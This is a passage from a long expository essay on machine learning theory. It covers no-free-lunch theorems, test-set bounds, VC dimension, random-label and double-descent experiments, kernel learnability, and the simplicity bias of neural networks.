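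This answer refutes the claim that all learners are equivalent, but it gives no reason to trust any of them. It also doesn't refute Wolpert's much weaker claim from 1992 that nobody can rule out a completely random universe by a priori reasoning.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald keep another weak claim, which needs no prior. Every learner that depends on data alone performs badly in some situation where another such learner performs well. Belot's results and the textbook theorem of Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David are instances. Wolpert's theorem gives another, because a learner whose error averages 1/2 over all targets must have an error of at least 1/2 on one of them. There are contrived exceptions. For example, if the only possible targets are "always tasty" and "never tasty", a single bowl reveals which is true. But most standard learning problems have no universal learner.

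This weaker claim doesn't undermine testing. It implies that every learner has some targets it learns badly, but we can check whether the present target is one of them by collecting more examples.

### What 10,000 fresh examples measure

Suppose someone fixes a function h and then draws n test examples from the distribution D. Let Zᵢ be 1 if h gets the i-th example wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The Zᵢ are independent, and each has an average value of R, the risk of h. The test error R̂ is their mean, (Z₁ + … + Zₙ)/n. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far R̂ is likely to be from R.

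Its proof uses the exponential function, exp(x) = eˣ. For a single example and any η > 0, the average of exp(η(Z − R)) is at most exp(η²/8). This holds because the logarithm of that average, as a function of η, has value and slope zero at η = 0, and its second derivative is always the variance of a quantity that can only be 0 or 1. Such a variance is never more than 1/4, so the logarithm is at most η²/8.

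Since the examples are independent, the averages multiply, and the average of exp(η(Z₁ + … + Zₙ − nR)) is at most exp(nη²/8). If the test error exceeds the risk by t or more, this exponential is at least exp(ηnt). A positive quantity reaches c times its average with probability at most 1/c, so such an excess has probability at most exp(nη²/8 − ηnt). Choosing η = 4t makes this as small as possible and gives exp(−2nt²). The same argument covers a test error that is too low by t, and adding the two probabilities gives

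Pr[ |R̂ − R| ≥ t ] ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²).

For 95% confidence, setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives t = √(ln 40 / (2n)). With 10,000 examples, t is 0.0136, so the test estimates the risk to within about 1.4 percentage points. With 1,000 examples the margin is 4.3 points, and with 100 it is 13.6. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples.

The formula doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs or the number of weights in the network, and it doesn't require h or the target to be simple. It holds for a network with a trillion weights and for a function generated by coin flips. Similarly, a pollster who questions 10,000 randomly chosen voters can estimate how the rest will vote without a theory of politics.

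The test measures risk, which includes errors on inputs seen in training, but this is not how it escapes the no-free-lunch theorems. A tester can discard every test example whose input also occurs in the training set. The remaining examples are independent draws from the unseen part of D, so the inequality applies directly to the off-training-set error, with n as the number of examples left.

### How the two results fit together

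Under the coin-flip prior, any function is right on each unseen input with probability 1/2. On 1,000 different unseen inputs, a score of 90% exceeds the expected score by 0.4, so by the one-sided bound its probability is below exp(−2 × 1,000 × 0.4²) = e⁻³²⁰, or about 10⁻¹³⁹. If the domain is large, test scores in a coin-flip world are accurate, because practically every function has a risk near 50% and scores near 50%.

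Suppose a network does get 900 of the 1,000 right. This is very strong evidence against the coin-flip prior. Consider a rival hypothesis on which the network is right with probability 0.9 on each new input, independently of the others. The record of right and wrong answers has probability 0.9⁹⁰⁰ × 0.1¹⁰⁰ under the rival and 0.5¹⁰⁰⁰ under the coin-flip prior, and the first number is about 10¹⁶⁰ times the second. Even someone who gave the rival a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ before the test should favour it afterwards by about 10⁶⁰ to one.

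A person who is *certain* of the coin-flip prior gives the rival a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. They must regard the 900 correct answers as an extremely improbable run of luck and expect the network to get half of the remaining inputs right. The no-free-lunch theorem correctly describes that expectation, but it is no reason for the rest of us to share it.

Hoeffding's inequality limits how often a given function gets a misleading score. It doesn't determine what share of good scores are misleading, because that also depends on how common good functions are. Similarly, a medical test may give few false alarms, but if nobody in the population has the disease, every positive result is a false alarm. In a coin-flip world with a large domain, any good score is almost certainly luck for the same reason.

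This distinction also explains a conclusion in Wolpert's 1996 article that seems to contradict standard learning theory. Suppose a learner makes few mistakes on a large training set, and its hypothesis class has a small Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how freely the class can fit arbitrary labels. Wolpert shows that one still cannot say that the learner's off-training-set error is small with high probability. He is right, because drawing that conclusion about the target from the data requires some prior over targets. For a test on fresh examples, though, the prior only has to give good functions a probability that is not absurdly small.

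Wolpert thinks that scientists' trust in contests that judge learners on hidden test sets corresponds to an implicit prior that is very hard to write down. He notes that scientists often argue about preferences for smooth targets or simple hypotheses, but nobody argues about this prior. The calculation above suggests that they have little to argue about, because people with very different priors nearly agree once a fixed function gets 900 of 1,000 fresh examples right.

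Sterkenburg and Grünwald resolve a similar puzzle about learners that choose from a finite class. Suppose one learner returns the function with the fewest training mistakes and another returns the function with the most. With a class of a million functions and 10,000 examples, the first learner's expected risk is within 2.6 percentage points of the best in the class for every D, and the second's is always within 2.6 points of the worst. The two learners still tie under the uniform prior because the best and worst functions in the class are then both expected to have risks close to 50%, at least when the domain is large enough that inputs rarely repeat. When the class contains a function much better than the others, the learner that minimises mistakes has the advantage.

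### What the test takes for granted

The derivation assumed that someone fixed h before drawing the test examples. If the test examples leak into the training data, a network can memorise them and score 100% whatever its risk. Choosing the best of several functions by their test scores also weakens the guarantee, though often only slightly. If a developer fixes 1,000 networks in advance and tests them all on the same 10,000 examples, a margin of 2.3 points holds for all of them at once. This margin comes from adding up, over the networks, the chance that each one's score misses its risk by more than the margin. In the arithmetic example, someone draws about 2.5 million functions until one passes five tests. The same calculation then gives a margin above 100 points, so passing guarantees nothing.

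The test also relies on the i.i.d. assumption, which here means that the test examples are drawn independently from the same source as the later inputs. The training data can come from anywhere. Unlike a preference for simple functions, this assumption allows any relation between inputs and labels. If there is a complete list of the relevant inputs, a tester can make the assumption true by sampling from the list at random. Next year's inputs are not yet available to sample, so a claim about them depends on their resembling the test examples.

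*No Free Dessert in Machine Learning*, an essay on a statistics newsletter, warns that such conditions exist mostly in introductory courses. One example is the claim that a model diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays better than radiologists do. To assess it, we have to ask whether the test images resemble those a radiologist sees in a year, with the same share of healthy patients and similar difficulty and quality. If they don't, the score still describes the model's performance on images like those in the test, but it doesn't support the claim about radiologists' work.

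Even where both conditions hold, a test score does not explain why training found a good function. Hoeffding's inequality applies equally to a network trained by gradient descent and one drawn at random. But a random draw would almost never score well, because fewer than one in 10¹³⁹ of the functions that fit the training data get at least 900 of a given 1,000 unseen inputs right. If training regularly returns one of these rare functions, the learner must have an inductive bias that suits the target. A good test score is evidence that training has returned such a function once, but it does not indicate what that bias is or whether it will suit the next task.

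### Inputs that are not evenly spread

The textbook theorem of Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David avoids the dispute about priors over targets, but its bad cases also use a uniform distribution, this time over a set of *inputs* twice as large as the training set. Critics often object that real inputs are not uniformly distributed. In *Overfitting has a limitation*, Suzuki and Wang (2025) respond with a version of the theorem for non-uniform distributions.

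They measure unevenness by *Rényi entropy*. For a distribution Q over inputs and a number α from 0 up to but not including 1, it is

H_α(Q) = ln( Σ Q(x)^α ) / (1 − α),

where the sum runs over the inputs that can occur. At α = 1, the Shannon entropy, −Σ Q(x) ln Q(x), takes its place. The quantity exp(H_α) acts as an effective number of inputs. If N inputs are equally likely, it equals N for every α. Suppose instead that one input has probability 0.9 and 1,000 others share the remaining 0.1 equally. The effective number is then 1,001 for α = 0, about 120 for α = 1/2 and about 2.8 for α = 1. A larger α gives less weight to rare inputs.

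Their version of the theorem holds for any number n₀ up to half the size of the domain. For every learner with at most n₀ training examples, there are a target and a distribution on which the learner does badly, and the distribution's effective number of inputs is at most 2n₀ for every α from 0 to 1. With two labels, the bounds on the learner's risk are the same as in the textbook theorem, while with ten labels its average risk is at least 9/20 instead of 1/4. The proof is to pick 2n₀ inputs, make them equally likely, give all others probability zero, and apply the textbook theorem to that smaller set.

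The worst case is therefore still a uniform distribution, but over fewer inputs, so the theorem guarantees a bad case only for smaller training sets. In a domain of a trillion inputs, the old theorem guarantees one for training sets of up to 500 billion examples. If we know that the effective number of inputs is at most 20,000, the new theorem guarantees one only up to 10,000 examples. With more examples than that, it no longer implies that any learner must fail.

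Suzuki and Wang also prove a positive result for every deterministic learner that ignores the order of its examples, whatever its hypothesis class. If the learner has enough examples relative to the effective number of inputs, the gap between its risk and its training error is probably small. The number of examples that suffices grows roughly in proportion to exp(H_α), apart from factors that depend on the desired accuracy and, more weakly, on the entropy. The two results therefore give largely the same growth rate for the data needed.

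The positive result is less informative about new inputs than it may appear. It must hold even for a learner that memorizes its training labels and happens to mislabel every other input. This learner has zero training error, and its risk equals the probability that the next input is new. The guaranteed gap between training error and risk can therefore be small only if new inputs are rare, but image classifiers and language models constantly receive inputs that were not in their training data.

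Suzuki and Wang accept that their theory cannot explain the practical success of large models. Reliably estimating the Rényi entropy of a real source would take at least as much data as their theory requires for learning. Their positive result also doesn't yet cover stochastic gradient descent, because the function it returns depends on random choices as well as the data.

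## If a neural network can fit any labels, why does it predict anything?

The classical response to the no-free-lunch theorems is to give up on a learner that can handle every target. If the learner chooses from a suitably limited hypothesis class, its training error is provably a good guide to its risk. Many older methods satisfy the conditions of this proof, but a series of experiments from 2016 onwards showed that large neural networks don't.

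### What makes a class learnable

Hoeffding's inequality covers a function that someone fixed before drawing the examples. A learner looks at the examples first and then picks a function that fits them, so its low training error may be luck. This can't happen if no function in the class has a misleading training error. A class H has *uniform convergence* if, for every tolerance ε and failure probability δ, there is a number of examples m that guarantees

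Pr[ |training error of h − risk of h| ≤ ε for all h in H at once ] ≥ 1 − δ,

whatever the distribution D. Every finite class has this property. Adding up Hoeffding's bound over its functions limits the probability of failure to 2|H| exp(−2mε²), which shrinks to zero as m grows.

Many useful classes are infinite, so we need a measure of size other than the number of functions. With two labels, a class *shatters* a set of inputs if its functions can produce every possible labelling of that set. The *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. In the oatmeal task, the eight rules that use at most one feature shatter a set of three bowls, one that is only hot, one that is only bright and one that only reeks. For example, "tasty if hot" labels only the hot bowl tasty, and "tasty if not hot" labels the other two tasty.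 The rules can't shatter any set of four bowls, because four bowls have 16 possible labellings and there are only eight rules. Their VC dimension is therefore 3, while that of all 256 functions is 8.

A class with VC dimension d can label m inputs in at most C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d) ways, where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of m. With d = 3 and m = 100 this is 166,751, out of about 10³⁰ possible labellings. The proof of uniform convergence compares the training set with an imaginary second sample of the same size, so only the labellings of those 2m inputs matter. Their number grows at most like a power of m, while the probability that a given one is misleading falls exponentially, so the probability that at least one is misleading goes to zero.

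If a class has infinite VC dimension, the textbook no-free-lunch theorem applies within it. For any m, the class shatters some set of 2m inputs, so it contains a function for every labelling of that set. One of these labellings is the theorem's bad target, so no number of examples is enough for every distribution. For two-label problems, a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The number of parameters does not determine whether the VC dimension is finite. Sterkenburg and colleagues mention the curves sin(αx), which have one parameter, α, and an infinite VC dimension.

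Uniform convergence guarantees only that a learner comes close to the best function in its class. If the true rule is f₄ (tasty exactly when hot and bright) and all bowls are equally likely, the best one-feature rules are wrong on a quarter of the bowls, and more data will not lower that error rate. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call many standard learners "model-dependent" for this reason. The user supplies a hypothesis class along with the data, and the bias comes from that class.

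### Two classes of 361 functions

The arithmetic example with the whole numbers from 0 to 18 shows that the size of a class of functions does little to determine what a learner predicts. The straight line f₁(x) = x and the cubic f₂(x) = x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 both fit the three observations, and each is the only fit in a different class of 361 functions. The class of all polynomials up to degree three contains both and has 19⁴ = 130,321 members. Nineteen of them fit the data, namely x + c(x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) for each c from 0 to 18. These give nineteen different answers at the input 0, so a learner that uses the whole class has no basis for a prediction there.

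A smaller class gives a definite answer, but it may be the wrong class. Suppose the target is f₁ and the learner uses the 361 cubics that begin x³ − 4x². The difference between f₁ and any of them is itself a cubic, which has at most three zeros, so the best function in the class is right on only three of the nineteen inputs. Its risk is 16/19, or 84%, if all inputs are equally likely. The training error would usually reveal the problem, because a cubic from this class can fit f₁ perfectly on only 51 of the 969 possible sets of three training inputs, or one in nineteen. The set 4, 8 and 11 is one of the 51. All these numbers are the same if the target is f₂ and the learner uses straight lines.

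Learning theory therefore gives us a reason to use a small class but doesn't tell us which one. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that we can apparently prove that a learner will avoid either overfitting (risk much higher than the training error) or underfitting (high error even on the training data), but not both.

### Training on random labels

For neural networks, one might hope that the architecture supplies a small and suitable class. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this idea by training standard networks twice. One run used the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 with their correct labels. The other used the same images, but with every label replaced by one of the ten categories at random. They also switched off the usual *regularisers*, which are additions to training meant to prevent overfitting. These were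 random cropping of the images and weight decay, a penalty on large weights. (The fully connected networks only had weight decay to switch off.)

| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, regularisers on | Test accuracy, regularisers off | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 89.1% | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 81.2% | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
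| Fully connected, three layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 53.4% | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |

When trained on random labels, the networks memorised nearly all of them but scored at chance level on the test set. Zhang and colleagues changed no training settings for this, and training took only a small constant factor longer. On ImageNet, which has over a million training images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network reproduced 95.2% of the random labels. Networks could also fit labels attached to images of pure noise.

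The same paper describes a network that shows why memorising needs so few weights. The network turns each image into one number by multiplying its pixel values by fixed weights and adding up the results, with weights chosen so that no two images get the same number. It then adds up n "hinge" units, one for each image. Each hinge outputs zero until a point just below its image's number and rises in a straight line after it. Taking the images in order of their numbers, the slope of the first hinge is set to give the first image its label. The second hinge outputs zero for the first image, so its slope can be set to give the second image its label without changing the first, and so on. For n images of d pixel values, this takes 2n + d weights, or 103,072 for CIFAR-10.

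These results also undermine the defence that training reaches only a small subset of the functions the network can represent. If that subset had a small enough capacity, training error would be close to risk with both correct and random labels. With random labels, risk is unavoidably about 90%, but training error was zero. Any bound on the gap that depends only on the network, the training method and the number of examples must cover both runs, so it must allow a gap of about 90 points, which makes it useless for the run with correct labels. This objection does not apply to a bound that also uses the labels or properties of the trained function.

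Regularisers do not explain why the networks predict well on new inputs either. They improved test accuracy, by 18 points in the ImageNet experiments, but without them the network still got 59.8% right, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for controlling the gap between training and test error.

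### Perfect fits that predict badly

Some functions fit real data but predict badly on new examples, so fitting the data can't by itself explain why networks predict well. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* by training networks on the usual objective plus a term that rewarded wrong answers on a second set of examples from the same source. They called the results "poisoned" networks.

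Poisoned networks are given an additional set of wrong answers to learn along with the ordinary training data. On a task with two classes of points arranged in spirals, they fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on the test, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5%. Huang and colleagues found such bad solutions close to every point they checked along the path that ordinary training took through the space of weights. On photographs of house numbers, an ordinary and a poisoned network both got every training example right, but the ordinary one scored 97.1% on the test and the poisoned one 28.2%. The experiment proves that the network can represent bad solutions, but it does not show how often they would turn up by accident, because the poisoned networks were deliberately taught wrong answers.

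Ordinary training can also end in a bad solution, even when it doesn't reward wrong answers. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) first trained networks on copies of the training images with random labels, then continued with the correct labels. On CIFAR-10, plain stochastic gradient descent settled near this bad starting point, reaching 100% training accuracy but only 56.0% test accuracy, compared with 84.8% from the usual random start. When they added weight decay and data augmentation (random crops and flips), the two starts led to test accuracies of 94.2% and 94.7%.

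This qualifies what Zhang and colleagues found about regularisers. A network with ordinary starting weights does well without them, but they can help it reach a good solution from starting weights that would otherwise lead to a bad one. The tendency to find good solutions therefore depends on the whole training procedure, including the starting weights, and not on gradient descent alone.

### Larger classes can do better

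In the classical picture, test error falls as a class of functions grows, because the class contains better functions, and then rises as the class becomes able to fit chance patterns in the training data. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, extended the curve past the *interpolation threshold*, the size at which the learner first fits the training data perfectly. Test error peaked near the threshold and then fell again, often below its earlier minimum. They named this pattern *double descent*.

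Their clearest case used 10,000 handwritten digits and a two-layer network whose first-layer weights were random and fixed, so training adjusted only the second layer. With 10,000 random features, just enough to fit the data perfectly, the network had no predictive ability. Its predictions improved greatly with more features and were best in the limit of infinitely many. A fully connected network trained on 4,000 digits followed a similar pattern, with the threshold for a perfect fit near 40,000 weights (4,000 examples times ten categories).

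This happens because there is typically only one perfect fit at the threshold, however contorted, while beyond it there are many, and the rule for choosing among them begins to matter. The random-feature experiments used the fit with the smallest *norm*, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Suppose the only example has the label 1 and all its features equal 1. With one feature, the weight must be 1, so the norm is 1. With four features, each weight can be 1/4, which lowers the norm to 1/2. Similarly, when Belkin and colleagues fitted a curve through ten points, going from 40 to 4,000 features reduced a scaled norm from about 695 to 159, and the curve became visibly smoother.

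So a larger class can give a learner with a given preference better candidates to choose from. The second descent still depends on the preference suiting the data, since there would be no such reason to expect improvement from a learner that picked the candidate with the *largest* norm within some limit.

Belkin and colleagues also found the effect outside neural networks, in ensembles of decision trees. Sterkenburg and colleagues report a later objection that, for several of these other methods, the curve returns to the classical U shape when capacity is measured in a better way than by counting parameters. The objection does not address deep learning. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) notes that wrong labels in the training set raise the peak at the threshold.

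### When some of the labels are wrong

Noise creates a more basic difficulty for the classical guarantee. Suppose the labels are so noisy that even the best possible function has a positive risk q. A learner that fits its training data perfectly has zero training error but a risk of at least q, so any valid bound on the gap between the two must be at least q, however many examples the learner has. Uniform convergence requires this gap to shrink towards zero as the number of examples grows, so a learner that fits noisy labels perfectly cannot be choosing from a class that has this property.

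With q = 0.2, such a learner might have a risk of 0.21, which is close to the lowest any learner could achieve. Sterkenburg and colleagues call bounds of this kind vacuous. The word is strong, since a bound of 0.2 would still rule out blind guessing between two labels, but no bound on the gap could establish the improvement with more data that uniform convergence guarantees.

Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, reviewed guarantees that others had proved for learners that fit their data perfectly. They found that these guarantees either assume labels without noise or become useless once noise is present.

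Fitting noise can harm a network's predictions. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) distinguishes *benign* overfitting, which leaves predictions excellent, from *tempered* overfitting, which makes them noticeably less accurate, and *catastrophic* overfitting, which ruins them. *Generalization in Deep Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook, advises against training until a network fits noisy data perfectly. Networks tend to learn correctly labelled examples before mislabelled ones, so stopping early can help. When Zhang and colleagues randomised more and more of the labels, test error rose steadily, even though the networks still used whatever signal remained.

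### How the results look in 2025 and 2026

The random-label experiments are now ten years old, and the work on double descent is eight years old. Few researchers still find it strange that a learner can fit its training data perfectly and still predict well. In 2023, *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* estimated that about 95% of double descent was understood, and described the open problem as determining when fitting noise does harm.

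Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, goes further and argues that none of this required a new theory of generalisation. He reproduces the effects in much simpler models. One is a degree-150 polynomial whose coefficients are penalised more heavily for higher powers of x. It can fit pure noise, but the penalty makes it return a straight line when the data lie on one. A Gaussian process, an older statistical method, reproduces the CIFAR-10 results with noisy labels. Wilson's general recipe is to combine a very flexible class of models with a preference for simpler solutions. He argues that frameworks much older than the experiments can describe this combination, even though VC dimension cannot.

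Sterkenburg and colleagues, writing in August 2026, agree that the experiments do not contradict classical theory. Its theorems give guarantees under conditions that large networks do not meet, but they do not imply that a learner without a guarantee must fail. Sterkenburg and colleagues doubt, however, that the appeal to simplicity completes the explanation, because someone still has to show why the preferred functions are good ones. Ebtekar and colleagues think it is still unclear, after much investigation, whether explanations of the classical kind apply to practical networks at all, and they cite evidence on both sides.

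Wilson seems right that the phenomena are not special to deep learning. But that broadens the question of why such models predict well without answering it, since his polynomial also predicts well only when the targets suit its penalty. These researchers disagree mostly about how much was surprising and what a preference for simplicity can explain. None of them thinks that the size of the function class alone explains why networks predict well.

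### What must account for the success

Huang and colleagues trained a ResNet, a common image network, with 269,722 weights and a linear model with 298,369 weights on the same CIFAR-10 images. Both fitted the training data perfectly, but the ResNet scored 92% on the test and the linear model 49%. The data were identical and the numbers of weights were similar, so neither can explain the difference. The set of functions a ResNet can represent doesn't guarantee its success either, since the poisoning and random-label experiments show that this set also includes perfect fits that predict badly.

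Training also could not be equally likely to produce every function that fits the training data, because a function drawn that way would almost never score well on new inputs. AI Optimists apply this point in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* to a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible sums. The share of functions that fit those sums and would also get even half of the test questions right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute.

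Training must therefore favour some of the functions that fit the training data over others, and those it favours must often be close to the target. The experiments reveal little about whether it favours a small norm, smoothness or something else, but they show that this preference cannot be sufficient by itself and must also match the real labels. When Zhang and colleagues randomised the labels without changing the network or the training method, the test score fell to chance.

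### A test for explanations

A neural network with enough units in one intermediate layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set of inputs as closely as one likes. This is a popular explanation of why neural networks work, but the no-free-lunch theorems provide a way to test such explanations, by checking whether they would still hold if the labels were coin flips. An explanation that applies unchanged to coin flips, as this one does, must be wrong or incomplete, because no learner predicts unseen coin flips better than chance.

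Universal approximation fails this test. The small Inception network could represent as many functions when it scored 9.8% on the test set as when it scored 85.8%. Other methods can also approximate any continuous function but predict much less accurately. For example, Zhang and colleagues used a standard Gaussian kernel, which makes predictions from the similarity between raw images. It fitted the CIFAR-10 training images perfectly but got only 54% of the test images right. Universal approximation explains why a large network need not underfit, but it doesn't explain which of the fitting functions training will return.

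The same test rules out the explanations that networks predict well because they have many weights or because gradient descent finds a perfect fit, since both remain true with random labels. The claim that networks tend to learn simple functions is better, because it specifies which functions they favour, but it is incomplete without the further claim that real targets are simple in the relevant sense, which is false when labels are chosen by coin flips. An explanation that passes the test can still be wrong. For example, one explanation could be that networks tend to learn smooth functions and real targets are smooth, and another could be that both tend to have short descriptions. The theorems give no reason to choose one over the other, so we have to measure what networks actually learn.

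## Which functions do neural networks favour?

The functions a network favours are easiest to identify when its layers are extremely wide. As the width grows without limit, training by gradient descent approaches *kernel regression*, an older method whose behaviour one can largely calculate in advance. A kernel K(x, x′) measures how similar two inputs are. Kernel regression predicts the label of a new input as a weighted sum of that input's similarities to the training inputs, with weights chosen so that the formula reproduces the training labels. An optional *ridge penalty* δ discourages large weights but makes the fit inexact. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021) proved a no-free-lunch law for this method.

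### A fixed budget

One can write a kernel as a sum over components,

K(x, x′) = λ₁φ₁(x)φ₁(x′) + λ₂φ₂(x)φ₂(x′) + …

Each φᵢ is a function of the input whose square averages 1, and the product of any two different φᵢ averages 0. Every target function is a weighted sum of the φᵢ. λᵢ is the *eigenvalue* of φᵢ, and the kernel favours components with large eigenvalues.

The *learnability* of a component φᵢ measures how well the method learns it when φᵢ itself is the target. It is the average, over all inputs, of φᵢ multiplied by the prediction the method makes after training on n examples. Learnability is 0 with no training data and 1 when the prediction is perfect. Simon and colleagues prove that, without a ridge penalty, the learnabilities of all the components add up to exactly n. With a penalty, they add up to less.

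To prove that the learnabilities add up to n, let A be the table of similarities between the n training inputs, and let uᵢ be the list of values φᵢ takes on them. With labels uᵢ and no penalty, the prediction at x is Σⱼ K(x, xⱼ)(A⁻¹uᵢ)ⱼ. Multiplying by φᵢ(x) and averaging over x turns each K(x, xⱼ) into λᵢφᵢ(xⱼ), because the other components average to zero. The learnability of φᵢ is therefore λᵢuᵢᵀA⁻¹uᵢ. The sum of λᵢuᵢuᵢᵀ over all components is A, by the definition of the kernel, so the learnabilities add up to the trace of A⁻¹A, which is n.

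The law fixes the total but not how the components share it. For that, Simon and colleagues derive an estimate that is not rigorous but agrees well with their experiments:

learnability of φᵢ = λᵢ / (λᵢ + κ),

where κ is the one positive number that satisfies

Σ λᵢ / (λᵢ + κ) + δ/κ = n.

The method learns a component almost fully if its eigenvalue is far above κ and hardly at all if its eigenvalue is far below κ. Each new example lowers κ. Raising one component's eigenvalue improves how well the method learns that component and can only reduce how well it learns the others.

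### The budget for eight bowls

The oatmeal task has eight inputs and therefore eight components. Each feature is coded as +1 for yes and −1 for no, and each verdict as +1 for tasty and −1 for not tasty. One set of components consists of the constant function, the three features, the three products of two features, and the product of all three. A very wide fully connected network has these components, and each component's eigenvalue depends only on how many features it contains.

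Suppose, with invented numbers, that the constant and the single features have eigenvalue 100 and the four products have eigenvalue 1. The learner has seen four different bowls and uses no penalty. Then

4 × 100/(100 + κ) + 4 × 1/(1 + κ) = 4,

which gives κ = 10. The learnability is 10/11 for the constant and for each single feature, and 1/11 for each product. If all eight eigenvalues were equal, every component would have a learnability of 1/2. The total is 4 in both cases.

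The estimate assumes that removing one component hardly changes κ, which is doubtful with only eight components. Another formula in the same paper also gives a different κ, about 27. However, calculating the learnabilities exactly for each of the 70 possible sets of four bowls gives averages of 0.93 and 0.07, so the estimate is close in this case.

With equal eigenvalues, any two different bowls have a similarity of zero, so the learner acts as a lookup table. It stores the four labels it has seen and predicts 0, halfway between tasty and not tasty, for the other four bowls. All of its learnability therefore comes from bowls in the training set. Unequal eigenvalues allow it to predict the unseen bowls, but this helps only for some targets. Averaged over the 70 training sets, the lookup table's mean squared error is 0.5. With unequal eigenvalues, the error is about 0.05 if the target is one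 of the favoured components and about 3.4 if it is one of the products.

An error of 3.4 is much worse than the error of 1 that comes from predicting 0 for every bowl. The error is this large because a few examples of a product can match a favoured function. For instance, the product of all three features is −1 on each of the four bowls with an even number of "yes" answers. A learner trained on only those four bowls predicts roughly −1 for every bowl and is wrong about all the others.

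Simon and colleagues regard their law as a stronger version of Wolpert's theorem because it requires averaging over only eight components in this example, instead of all 256 functions. But their law applies only to kernel regression, while Wolpert's theorem applies to every learner.

The favoured components are not always the ones that people would call simple. The product of all the features, or *parity*, has a very short description, because it depends only on whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even. Yet Simon and colleagues show that for an odd number d of features, any kernel of this type trained on n examples of parity has a mean squared error of at least (1 − n/2ᵈ⁻¹)², for n up to 2ᵈ⁻¹. With 21 features, reducing the error to 0.25 takes at least 524,288 examples.

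### When the limit stops applying

Simon and colleagues compared their formulas' predictions with the results of trained networks that had four hidden layers of 500 units. They used artificial tasks and two-category subsets of MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. The predicted learnabilities and errors matched the measured ones well, and in one experiment they still matched when the layers had only 20 units. On a circle of ten points, the learnabilities added up to exactly n for kernel regression and approximately n for wide networks.

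These tasks are small, and larger ones are likely to break a condition the theory depends on. In the limit of infinite width, each weight moves so little during training that the similarities between inputs do not change. In a practical network, the weights can move far enough to change what the hidden units respond to, which also changes the kernel. Researchers call this *feature learning*. A component's eigenvalue may therefore start small and become large, so the initial eigenvalues no longer predict what the network will learn.

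Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, think feature learning probably explains much of deep networks' advantage over other methods on large data sets, but they say that understanding of it is still at an early stage. They note that kernel calculations show how a bias must line up with the data, but not where the bias comes from or why it so often suits real tasks.

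### Drawing weights at random

Researchers can study where the bias comes from by looking at a network before any training. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, defined the *parameter-function map* as the rule that takes each setting of a network's weights to the function the network computes. Different settings can give the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others, so drawing weights at random produces a very uneven distribution over functions.

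The oatmeal network with four adjustable numbers already shows this. If each number is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, the network computes "never tasty" about 20% of the time and "always tasty" about 20% of the time. The 102 other functions it can compute account for the remaining 60%.

The effect on prediction is larger still. The network can compute all four of the functions that fit the six bowls, so nothing in its hypothesis class settles what it will say about the two hot, bright ones. A learner that picked one of the four functions at random would return "never tasty" a quarter of the time. But if we draw *weights* at random and keep only the draws that fit the six bowls, about 95% of them compute "never tasty". A flat distribution over functions teaches us nothing about the unseen bowls, whereas this unremarkable distribution over weights gives a confident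 prediction. (The prediction is wrong if the truth is f₄, of course.)

### Functions of seven yes-or-no inputs

Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled up to ten billion random settings of the weights in a network with seven yes-or-no inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units, and counted how often each function appeared. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs, and therefore 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions, almost all of which the network can express.

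The frequencies closely followed Zipf's law, familiar from word counts, in which the r-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/r. Under this law, the r-th most common function has a probability of about 1/(89r). If the law holds down to the rarest function, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. This is an extrapolation, since ten billion draws can show only the top ten or so of those orders. Changing the distribution of the weights had little effect on how frequency fell with rank.

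The researchers wanted to test whether the common functions were simple. The ideal measure would be Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the function, but no algorithm can compute it in general, so they used a substitute based on the Lempel-Ziv method of compressing files. They wrote each function's 128 outputs in a fixed order as a string of 0s and 1s, then scanned the string and counted the new patterns. A constant or repeating string has few new patterns and therefore low complexity, while a string of coin flips has many. All the functions that came up often had low complexity. Measuring complexity by the size of a function's smallest logical expression gave a similar result.

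A general bound from earlier work on other systems predicts this form of bias. If K(f) is the approximate complexity of f, then

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where a and b depend on the map but not on the particular function. The reasoning behind it starts from the fact that anyone who knows the map can work out, at least in principle, how likely each function is. They can then give short code words to likely functions and long ones to unlikely functions, as Morse code does with letters. A function with probability P needs about log₂(1/P) bits. A common function therefore always has a short description, namely a description of the map plus a short code word. If the map itself is simple, the first part adds little, so a complex function cannot be common.

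The bound allows simple functions to be rare too. It limits the form a bias can take but, as Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge, doesn't prove that a given map is biased. The evidence that neural networks are biased comes from the sampling.

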